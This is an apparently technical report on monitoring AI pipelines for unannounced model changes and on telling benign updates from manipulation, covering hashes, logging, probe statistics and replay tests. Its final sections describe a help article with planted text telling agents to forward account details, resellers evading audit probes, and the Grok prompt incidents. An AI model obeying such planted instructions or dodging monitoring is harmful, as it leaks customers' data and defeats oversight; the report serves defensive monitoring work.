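The case for pinning a monitored pipeline's model is strong despite these drawbacks. The operator can strengthen permissions and filters without waiting for a new model. They can also test the replacement first and schedule the migration for a quiet week. With an alias, the model changes on the provider's schedule, and the monitor's thresholds may be wrong before anyone has checked them. But an operator who pins a model and forgets about it gets the delay without the benefit of a planned migration.

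### Content hashes and self-hosting

A stronger kind of pin uses a hash, which is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code. Replicate, one of the hosting companies on the scorecard, identifies every deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. Customers who record the hash during testing can later check that the deployed version is identical to the one they tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample.

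A version hash is much better evidence of what ran than a model name, but the customer still depends on Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. The hash also doesn't record the hardware or how busy it is, so the same version may give slightly different answers from one run to the next.

A company that runs a model on its own machines can calculate the hash itself. It can also fix the version of the serving software, log every change and keep the model for as long as it likes, so it can replay a year-old ticket on the same system. But it has to buy or rent the hardware, apply security patches and find its own bugs. It is also limited to models with downloadable weights, which excludes Claude and GPT-6.

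Self-hosting doesn't prevent drift on its own, because upgrading the serving software can disturb a baseline as badly as a change made by a provider. But a company that hosts its own model can find out what was changed.

A reasonable compromise for the support agent is to use a pinned hosted model for the replies, which need the more capable model, and to self-host only the small models in the monitor.

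### What to record for each call

If an alarm goes off, the operator needs to know what was different about the calls that caused it. The table lists a practical minimum to record for each call, in addition to the time, input, output and tool calls.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | A moved alias, a redirect or a fallback |
| Host, region and API version | A fault on one cloud, or new API rules |
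| Backend fingerprint, if the API returns one | Some changes to the provider's serving setup |
| Hash of the prompt template | An edited prompt |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Changed randomness, or more or less reasoning |
| Routing decision and the reason for it | A change in the mix of models |
| Versions of tools and their descriptions | A new tool, a renamed field or a tampered description |
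| Version of the document index and IDs of retrieved documents | New or poisoned articles |
| Monitor version, including its baseline, threshold, embedding model and judge | A change in the monitor instead of the pipeline |

The requested and returned model names are the most useful pair to log. Suppose the support agent's replies suddenly got longer on October 8, 2026. If the operator had logged only the requested name, every record would show gemini-3.7-flash. If the response also included the name of the model that answered, and the operator logged it, the records would show gemini-3.8-flash from that day on, and the operator could see within minutes that the longer replies began with the redirect. This wouldn't rule out an attack on the same day, but it would give the operator a good reason to compare the new replies with a different baseline.

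Some providers return a backend fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that handled a request. If the fingerprint changes, the provider has probably changed something, but the provider decides what the fingerprint covers, so some changes may not alter it.

Customers are losing control of sampling settings such as temperature. OpenAI noted at the release of GPT-6 Astra that the model does not accept a custom temperature. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Operators who set the temperature to zero to keep the noise floor low will have to measure that floor again after moving to one of these models or API versions. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is now often the more important setting to log.

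Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a similar record for banks' AI agents. Each call produces an entry with the agent's identifier, the time, a hash of the input, the reasoning, the tools used and what they returned, and the final output. The entries go into a tamper-evident log that risk staff can read without going through the business team that runs the agent. Banks typically keep such records for about seven years, far longer than most hosted models stay available.

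They store the model's version and the prompt's hash separately, in a configuration file for each agent. This avoids repeating them in every entry, but the file describes what the agent should be using, so after a redirect like Google's it would still contain the old name. They partly address this by checking the provider's API for version changes hourly for the riskiest agents, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the rest. Recording the returned name on each call is simpler and leaves no gap between checks.

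Some changes do not show up in any of these fields. On September 25, a pipeline using GPT-6 Sol would have logged the same model name, prompt and settings before and after the image fix. The operator should keep a dated list of provider announcements next to the call records, so that anyone investigating an alarm from that day can find the fix. Eight of the nine providers on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard publish a changelog, but only two publish one that a program can read, so somebody may have to copy the entries by hand. Detecting unannounced changes requires regular tests with a fixed set of prompts.

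### Catching an unapproved prompt edit

A prompt hash is a simple way to check that the pipeline is using the prompt that staff approved. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend a prompt registry that stores each approved system prompt with its hash. Whenever the agent runs, the software hashes the prompt in use and compares the result with the registered hash. If they differ, it raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change.

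Suppose the approved prompt tells the support agent to ask a manager before issuing any refund above $50, and a colleague changes the figure to $500 without telling anyone. The extra character is easy to miss in a prompt several pages long, but the prompt's hash no longer matches the approved one, so the check stops the agent before it answers the next ticket. Without the check, the first sign might be a rise in refunds a week later, which the operator could easily mistake for fraud.

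The software has to hash the template before it adds the ticket, the retrieved articles or the date. Otherwise every ticket would produce a different hash and every check would fail. The software also has to hash the descriptions of the agent's tools, because the model receives them along with the prompt.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would check the riskiest agents on every call, the middle tier daily and the rest weekly. A weekly check could miss a prompt that was changed on Monday afternoon and restored on Friday. Calculating a hash takes far less time than calling a model, so there is little reason not to check every agent on every call. Suspending an agent after a mismatch is a harsh response when most mismatches will probably come from hurried colleagues. For a support desk, going back to the last approved prompt while someone investigates may be better than leaving customers without replies.

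The simulation did not test the registry, but the comparison is simple and needs no statistical threshold. It is also easier to set up when prompts are stored with the rest of the company's code. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but it scheduled that feature to end on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the prompt text into their applications. Version control can then show who changed a prompt and when.

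The registry protects against an attacker only if the people and programs that can edit the live prompt can't also edit the registered hash. It doesn't detect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives in a ticket or document and leaves the template unchanged. In Costello's ServiceNow test, the agent's prompt could have matched its registered hash while the agent emailed out someone else's data.

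## Detecting a model change that was not announced

Some changes, such as OpenAI's fix to GPT-6 Sol's image encoding, do not appear in the call records. An operator can detect unannounced changes by sending the model a probe set (a fixed set of prompts) at regular intervals and testing whether the answers have changed.

### Fixed probes and the noise floor

A probe is a prompt that stays the same from week to week, unlike customers' tickets. If the operator sends it straight to the model with fixed settings, bypassing retrieval and tools, neither customers nor an attacker who plants text in a ticket can affect the answer. If the answers to such a probe change, the cause is either chance or something on the provider's side.

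Much of the variation in a model's outputs is due to chance. Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness of sampling among likely tokens, but two other sources of variation remain.

Batching can make a model give different outputs for the same prompt. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of this kind of variation. It draws on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, Thinking Machines ran one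 prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. When it changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all the completions were identical.

Hardware is the other source of variation, since a provider may send successive requests to different machines. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how often small models gave safe answers to a fixed set of questions. The results for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

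Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts 20 to 30 times each. At temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave about seven different answers per 30 runs (24%), and a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave about three (9%). At temperature 0.7, almost every answer from both models was new. Nicholson counted any difference in wording, so many of these answers probably meant the same thing. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the wording of a probe's answer changed would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

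The operator has to measure the noise floor before relying on a probe. To do this, the operator collects two sets of answers while there is no sign of a change and compares them with the same test that the monitor will use. Repeating this over several days, at busy and quiet hours, captures the effect of server load. Kaplan calls such a comparison a null test and ran it on 40 model configurations. On one group of questions, two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

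### Log-probability tracking

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token, so a probability of 0.61 becomes about −0.50. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with the reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses them to detect changes in five steps:

1. Send a very short prompt, the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
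2. Repeat the request *N* times for the baseline and *N* times for the new sample. The researchers used ten of each in their benchmark.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a token is missing from one response, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each sample, then calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
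5. Shuffle the responses between the two samples many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real one.

If there are *n* tokens, and token *i* has an average log probability of *a*ᵢ in the baseline and *b*ᵢ in the new sample, the statistic in step 4 is:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Step 5 is a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, it shouldn't matter which responses are labeled "before" and which "after", so the real *S* should be similar to the values from shuffled labels. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an *S* at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

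Here is a small case with invented figures, three tokens and three responses on each side.

| Token | Before | Mean | After | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.49, −0.50, −0.51 | −0.50 | −0.59, −0.60, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "The" | −1.50, −1.51, −1.49 | −1.50 | −1.31, −1.29, −1.30 | −1.30 | 0.20 |
| "I" | −2.41, −2.39, −2.40 | −2.40 | −2.70, −2.71, −2.69 | −2.70 | 0.30 |

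*S* is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20. There are 20 ways to divide six responses into two groups of three. The real division gives 0.20, as does the same division with the groups swapped. The other 18 mix old and new responses and give between 0.05 and 0.08. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1. The two samples don't overlap, but three responses per group are too few for a convincing result. With ten per group, there are 184,756 divisions, and the lowest possible p-value falls to about 0.00001.

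The example also shows why log probabilities are much more informative than text. The probability of "Hello" fell from 61% to 55%. An operator who could see only the chosen token would need about 1,100 responses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level.

### Comparison with two longer tests

The researchers compared their method with two others. The first, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), needs only the text of replies. It counts the positions where two replies match, then checks whether replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source. The second repeats 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and tracks the accuracy on each one.

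To test all three, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned the models for 1 to 512 steps, deleted some of the weights, or added random noise to the weights.

| Method | Prompts | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Repeated benchmark questions | 100 | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
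| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The AUC intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra benchmark questions overlap, so the difference in overall AUC is not decisive. The gap is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking still had an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in a thousand was deleted. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed one weight in sixteen deleted, and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model.

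According to the paper's token counts, the costs cover one round of prompts an hour, but each test pools ten rounds from each period. An operator who wanted ten fresh rounds for a new test every hour would pay ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking and $3,320 a year for the algebra questions.

### A survey of 189 endpoints

The researchers then sent "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints from ten providers. Over more than four months, they collected 1.7 million responses and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

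For this count, they used two thresholds instead of the permutation test. They calculated *S* between two adjacent windows of 24 responses for each endpoint, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 is a big shift, in which a typical token becomes 2.7 times more or less likely. The survey therefore probably missed many smaller changes.

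Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the weights. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so rates give a fairer comparison than counts. Assuming every endpoint run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure served a closed model, closed models had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about 0.3 a year per endpoint, and open-weight models had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which account for more than half of the closed models' monitoring time.

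No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case, on the host Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts numbers into text. In most cases, the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

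### 8,760 tests a year

Frequent testing produces many false alarms. A test at the 1% level raises a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing has changed, so an operator who runs one every hour, or 8,760 times a year, should expect about 88 false alarms a year.

| Rule for an hourly test | Expected false alarms a year |
|---|---|
| Alarm at the 5% level | 438 |
| Alarm at the 1% level | 88 |
| Alarm at the 0.1% level | 9 |
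| Alarm at the 0.01% level | 0.9 |
| Alarm at the 1% level, confirmed by an independent test at the 1% level | 0.9 |

If successive tests share data, as they do with overlapping 24-hour windows, the expected number of false alarms is the same, but they come in clusters.

The simplest remedy is a stricter level, but the permutation test must be able to reach it. With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value can only be a multiple of 0.001. A result of zero means that none of the shuffles matched the real *S*, but the true p-value may still be above 0.0001. An unchanged model will produce a zero about once in every 1,001 tests. An operator who set the level at 0.0001 and counted zeros as alarms would therefore get about nine false alarms a year instead of the intended one. Using that level reliably takes at least 10,000 shuffles, and preferably 100,000. The extra shuffles need no more API calls, so they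 add only a little computing time.

The other remedy is to repeat the test before telling anyone. If the two tests are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. But if both use the same baseline responses, an unrepresentative baseline can cause both alarms. The operator can avoid this by setting aside a second batch of baseline responses in advance and using it only for confirmation. Waiting a few hours before repeating the test also helps, in case heavy traffic caused the first alarm. A real change will usually persist, so the main drawback is delay.

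A third approach accumulates evidence over time. *Who Drifted* reports that a common alternative, rerunning a test at the 5% level after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. The paper replaces it with an e-process, which works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the chance of the gambler's money ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks every hour for years.

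### When log probabilities are withheld

Log-probability tracking works only if the API returns log probabilities. In a 2025 check of OpenRouter, 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) returned them. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when called through OpenRouter.

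*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a cheap way to detect model changes through APIs that return only text. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, an unchanged model alternates between these tokens because of small calculation differences. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one token more likely than the others, and the model then returns that token every time.

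Border inputs are prompts for which a model's first token varies between repeated requests. The operator finds them by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They then collected 50 reference outputs for each of five border inputs and compared them with three new outputs per input at every check. On altered versions of nine small models, this method had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly tests would cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing had an AUC of 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

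The test needs more than one border input because, if two tokens are exactly tied, three samples from an unchanged model will all give the same token a quarter of the time. The chance of this on all five prompts is about 0.1%. In live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues also required a shift to last at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found changes on eight. One was confirmed by the public changelog of the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

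Border inputs require a very low temperature and a visible first token. The method is a poor fit for GPT-6 Astra because customers cannot set the model's temperature or turn off its reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues also could not get the method to work on two Amazon cloud endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

An operator can still compare the distribution of ordinary text answers, which takes more requests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the frequencies act as a fingerprint. The test sends five such prompts 50 times each, compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each prompt, and combines the five results into one p-value.

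Miao and colleagues tested this method on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models they analysed in detail, the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. One audit of GPT-6 Sol cost 3.5 cents, or about $13 a year for daily tests and $307 for hourly ones. They designed the method to catch resellers that substitute one model for another, but an update to the same model may be harder to detect. Changing the settings can also trigger the test even if the model is the same, so the operator needs to keep its own settings fixed.

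Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, tested smaller changes. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests in each test, converts the answers into vectors and accumulates evidence of a shift across tests. When they changed a model they hosted themselves, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and different serving software at the next test. It needed 18 tests to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

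The same study also monitored hosted copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, nearly every test of DeepInfra's copy indicated a change, while tests of Moonshot's own endpoint indicated none. A real update to an endpoint as unsteady as DeepInfra's would be hard to distinguish from the usual noise.

An operator who uses a hosted open-weight model can also test it against a trusted local copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test that takes one answer to each prompt from the API and typically 100 from the local copy. The test uses the local model's probabilities to check whether the API's answers are as likely as they should be. It requires no log probabilities from the provider, but the operator needs hardware that can run the model.

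### How much change a null result could hide

A test that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the model is unchanged, because it may have used too few probes to detect a change. Kaplan recommends reporting two figures with every such result.

The minimum detectable change is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. It equals 2.8 standard errors, whatever the test's result. The equivalence bound shows how large a change could still have occurred, given a particular result. It is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval.

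Suppose the operator of the support agent sends 400 different probe tickets that ask for unjustified refunds. The model refused 90% of them in March and refuses 89% now. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.17 percentage points.

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × 2.17 = 6.1 points

equivalence bound = 1 + 1.645 × 2.17 = 4.6 points

The operator can then report that the refusal rate has probably moved by no more than 4.6 points in either direction. That may be good enough for small refunds but not for large ones. Detecting a change as small as 2 points would take about 3,700 tickets. Pairing the two answers to each ticket, as Kaplan does, usually reduces the number needed. Rewording the same ticket six times doesn't provide six independent tickets, because the answers will tend to agree.

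Kaplan's experiments also show that a null result in one reasoning mode may not hold in another. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice that was 75% harmful. The test questions checked whether it would seek more access or resources than its task required. With reasoning on, it gave the safe answer 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, which was within the 3-point equivalence bound. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the safe answer 30 points less often.

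The 3-point bound was correct for the reasoning effort that Kaplan tested, except that it left out variation between server instances, but it did not apply to the other reasoning effort. An operator should therefore probe the model with the same reasoning effort that the pipeline uses, and test again if that setting changes. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in small models, so the figures don't measure how much a typical provider update changes behaviour.

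### Irrelevant changes and hidden ones

A more sensitive probe will more often detect changes that don't affect the pipeline. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which might not alter any of the support agent's decisions. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, a change customers may not have noticed.

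After a log-probability alarm, it makes sense to run a more expensive set of probes that resemble the pipeline's work. For an agent, these should test which tools it chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model fixed scenarios, records how often it picks each available tool, and measures how far those frequencies are from a reference. For the support agent, one scenario might be a customer who asks for a refund on a two-year-old purchase. If the model used to look up the account first in 95% of runs and now does so in 60%, the update clearly matters. These results also help to judge an alarm about possible manipulation.

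Probes can also miss a change that affects only some requests. A text probe could not have detected OpenAI's image fix, and a probe that sends the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger the safety classifiers that sent some Claude Fable 5 requests to another model. A test of the first token may miss a change that only makes replies end sooner.

Partial faults are hard to detect for the same reason. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, an operator sending one probe an hour would have had an 82% chance of reaching no wrong servers in a day. At the peak of 16%, about four of 24 probes would have reached one, but averaging the results would have diluted their effect. Anthropic's sticky routing made detection harder still, since probes sent in a single session could all have gone to a healthy server while other customers had repeated problems.

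A dishonest reseller could also recognise the probes. Miao and colleagues warn that it might send suspected tests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A one-letter prompt sent every hour would be easy to spot, but an archived ticket looks like ordinary work.

A practical schedule for the support agent is to send the prompt "x" every hour, if the API returns log probabilities, and a few dozen archived tickets every day, where the provider's terms allow it. The tickets should include long ones, some with screenshots, and some that mention malware or other subjects likely to trigger a safety classifier. The operator should send each in a new session, using the same account, region and settings as real traffic. This would cover more of the ways a model can change, but a customer would probably still report a fault that affects one request in a thousand before these tests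 detected it.

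## Telling a benign change from manipulation

Suppose the company moves the support agent to a new model version on a Monday. By Tuesday afternoon the monitor has raised forty alarms, most of them because the agent emailed addresses outside the company. The new model is the obvious suspect. But an attacker may have struck on the same day, or may have planted instructions weeks ago that only the new model obeys. The operator can investigate in six steps:

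1. Preserve the logs.
2. Compare the time the shift began with the record of changes.
3. Send clean probes to the model.
4. Check whether the shift is general or confined to certain users, documents or tools.
5. Replay sessions on the old and new models.
6. Work out what the changed behaviour achieves, and for whom.

Logs come first because they can disappear. Replays come late because they are slow, and the earlier steps show what is worth replaying.

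If customers' records may be leaving the company, the operator should stop the possible leak before investigating its cause. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by severity so that staff handle the most damaging ones first, and containing them by, for example, disabling a vulnerable API or rolling back a model. A gentler measure for the support agent is to hold outgoing emails until a person approves them. The agent will still try to send them, so the operator can keep collecting evidence while preventing further harm.

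### Logs and timing

The operator should copy the call records, tool logs, agent memory and full text of every document the agent retrieved to storage that the pipeline cannot write to. Saving only a document's ID isn't enough, because an attacker can edit or delete a planted article once it has worked. Colleagues can also destroy evidence by trying to fix a prompt before anyone has saved the version that caused the trouble.

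Logs can also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events the software sent with those the analytics system received. A mismatch may mean tampering, but an ordinary outage also produces one.

The next step is to find when the shift began, which is usually earlier than the first alarm. A monitor that averages a day of traffic can take hours to raise an alarm, so the operator has to look for the first unusual session in the raw logs. If that session came minutes after a recorded change, and the shift affected only calls that used the changed component, the change probably contributed.

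A shift in the baseline that begins within a day after a recorded change is much weaker evidence of a benign cause than one that begins within an hour. If the record contains ten changes a month, counting prompts, tools, documents and the provider's announcements, an attack that began at a random moment would have a nearly 30% chance of falling within 24 hours after one of them, and about a 1.4% chance of falling within an hour. An attacker who reads release notes might also choose the day of an update because staff expect alarms then.

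A close match in time also doesn't show who made the change or why. Zhang and colleagues treat drift as a security threat that can arise naturally or through an attack, and they want the change record to help distinguish the two. They would require an approval for every edit to a system prompt or configuration, and they would record version numbers and refresh times for the document index so that staff notice if, say, 80% of what the agent retrieves suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. For a model the company hosts itself, they would also record who submitted each update and check its cryptographic signature, because an attacker with access to the model store could replace the file behind a name such as "latest". The pipeline would load the poisoned model at its next restart, and the change would look like a routine update to anyone checking only the dates.

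These recommendations come from a position paper, which did not test how often such records lead investigators to the right answer. But two incidents at Elon Musk's xAI show why approvals are worth checking.

### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025). When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok brought up the same subject.

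Most of the six steps would have pointed to an ordinary update. The behaviour started abruptly, affected unrelated users, and didn't depend on any document they supplied. The investor Paul Graham wrote that it looked like a bug from a recent patch. But Golbeck noticed that the answers kept making nearly identical points, and concluded that somebody had hard-coded them.

xAI explained nearly two days later that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Its statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, said that the change had circumvented the company's code review for prompts. Nor was it the first such case. In February, as the Associated Press recalls, an employee had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump without asking anyone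 for confirmation.

The change was therefore both an update and a manipulation. Staff at xAI could have discovered this within minutes by checking whether the change had been approved. A customer whose pipeline depended on such a system could not have checked this, and could only have established that something upstream had changed.

The July incident had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's account that an update to upstream code at about 11 p.m. on July 7 accidentally restored old instructions. Under these, Grok was to reply "just like a human" and reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. This made Grok susceptible to extremist posts already on X, and it produced antisemitic replies until xAI disabled it 16 hours after the update. xAI called this a bad update and did not describe it as unauthorised.

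Early explanations covered only part of the cause. Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On the same day, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to changes in the system prompt. xAI later said the replies came from the combination of the restored instructions and users' posts. The company found the responsible lines by ablation, or removing parts of a system and rerunning it to see what changes.

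Musk unveiled a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, so a customer who first noticed the offensive replies that week might have blamed the new model. The New Arab reports that Grok 4 was unrelated to the July 7 update.

Even a public change record could have missed the cause. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, but Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed in July did not appear in the published history. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand. An empty change record is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, especially if someone has to remember to update it.

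### Clean probes and the scope of the shift

If the model's answers to clean probes sent directly to it have changed by more than the noise floor, an update probably contributed, but that doesn't rule out an attack. If they haven't, the cause is more likely to be in the pipeline's prompts, documents, tools or traffic.

Steady answers can be falsely reassuring. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons change in a way that an attacker could exploit. A probe that recorded only the decisions would miss this. Their drift monitor is meant to detect the change from the agent's written reasoning, though they warn that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The support agent's probes should record the arguments of each tool call as well as the choice of tool.

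It also helps to send a second set of probes through the whole pipeline, with retrieval switched on. If the results of these probes have changed but those of the direct probes have not, the cause lies between the ticket and the model.

The operator can then divide the affected sessions by customer, retrieved document, tool, prompt version and returned model name. A shift that appears everywhere suggests a change in the model or a shared prompt, while one confined to sessions with a particular help article suggests that the article is the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for documents that recur in sessions with safety violations, a single document that dominates the search results of unrelated users, and a spike in one kind of request that has no business explanation.

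Such a count should be compared with how often the article appears in all sessions. An article about passwords might appear in 30% of the flagged sessions simply because it appears in 30% of all sessions. An operator who checks 500 articles at the 1% significance level should also expect about five to stand out by chance.

The scope of a shift does not reliably show whether it is benign. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault was benign, but it affected some customers repeatedly and others not at all. Similarly, a renamed database field affects only the sessions that use that database. A poisoned tool description, however, reaches every session in which the agent can see the tool, so the attack can look like a general update.

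### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule can combine these findings by multiplying the odds of manipulation before the investigation by a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio is the chance of that finding if the cause is manipulation, divided by its chance if the cause is a benign change.

Suppose nine of the company's last ten waves of alarms came from benign changes, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a benign cause. The operator then finds that the probes have not changed and that the shift is confined to one source.

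| Finding (invented figures) | Chance if manipulation | Chance if benign change | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes unchanged | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Shift confined to one source | 60% | 5% | 12 |

odds of manipulation = (1/9) × 9.5 × 12 = 12.7

probability of manipulation = 12.7 / (12.7 + 1) = 93%

Together, the two findings raise the probability of manipulation from 10% to 93%. But multiplying their likelihood ratios assumes that the findings are independent once the cause is known. For example, among benign changes, unchanged probes must be no more common when the shift is confined to one source than when it is general.

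The two findings are probably not independent when the change is benign. If a colleague rewrites a help article, the shift will be confined to that article, and the results of probes that bypass retrieval will stay the same. If this is true of every benign change confined to one source, the chance of seeing both findings after a benign change is 5%, instead of 10% × 5% = 0.5%. The chance under manipulation is 95% × 60% = 57%, if the findings are independent in that case. The combined ratio therefore falls from 114 to 57 / 5 = 11.4, and the probability of manipulation falls from 93% to 56%.

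The calculation also assumes that the cause is either a benign change or manipulation, not both. After Monday's update, the support agent's probes would probably have changed. The likelihood ratio for changed probes is 5% / 90%, or 1/18, so even with the shift confined to one source, the odds of manipulation would be (1/9) × (1/18) × 12 = 0.074, a probability of 7%. Most operators would close the case at that point, and they would miss an attack if the new model had started obeying instructions that an attacker had planted earlier.

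### A replay with two models and two sets of inputs

A replay runs archived inputs again, with simulated tools so that no email leaves the company. To test whether the model update and the inputs together caused a change, the operator needs to vary each separately.

Suppose the flagged sessions share one help article, which contains a paragraph instructing AI agents to forward account details to an outside address. The operator selects 1,000 archived tickets for which the agent retrieved that article and makes a copy of each with the paragraph removed from the article. The operator then runs both sets on the old and new models, for a total of 4,000 sessions. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other two rows show other possible results.

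| External-send calls per 1,000 sessions (invented figures) | Old model, clean inputs | New model, clean inputs | Old model, suspect inputs | New model, suspect inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The support agent's result | 4 | 6 | 5 | 31 |
| If the update alone were responsible | 4 | 30 | 5 | 31 |
| If the planted text alone were responsible | 4 | 6 | 29 | 31 |

The new model alone raises the number of calls from 4 to 6, and the suspect inputs alone raise it from 4 to 5. If these effects added up, the new model would make 7 calls on the suspect inputs. It makes 31, so the combination adds another 24.

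The update and the attack were therefore both responsible. The attacker's paragraph was already in the help centre but had almost no effect on the old model. The update made the pipeline susceptible to it. Much the same happened to Grok in July 2025, when restored instructions combined with posts that were already on X.

This affects the remedy. Rolling back the model would cut the calls on these tickets from 31 to 5 and seem to prove that the update was to blame, but the paragraph would still be there for the next model to read. Deleting the paragraph would cut the calls to 6, but the new model might follow the next planted instruction. The operator needs to remove the paragraph, search for others like it, and test the new model against planted instructions before letting it handle email.

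The combined effect of 24 calls is too large to attribute to chance. If the four counts vary independently as rare events do, its standard error is √(4 + 6 + 5 + 31) = 6.8, and 24 is 3.5 times that. The model alone added only 2 calls, with a standard error of √(4 + 6) = 3.2, so the update may have had no effect on clean inputs.

The operator should choose tickets by the article they retrieved, including tickets that raised no alarm. Choosing only flagged sessions would over-represent tickets that prompt many emails for innocent reasons, making the article look more dangerous than it is.

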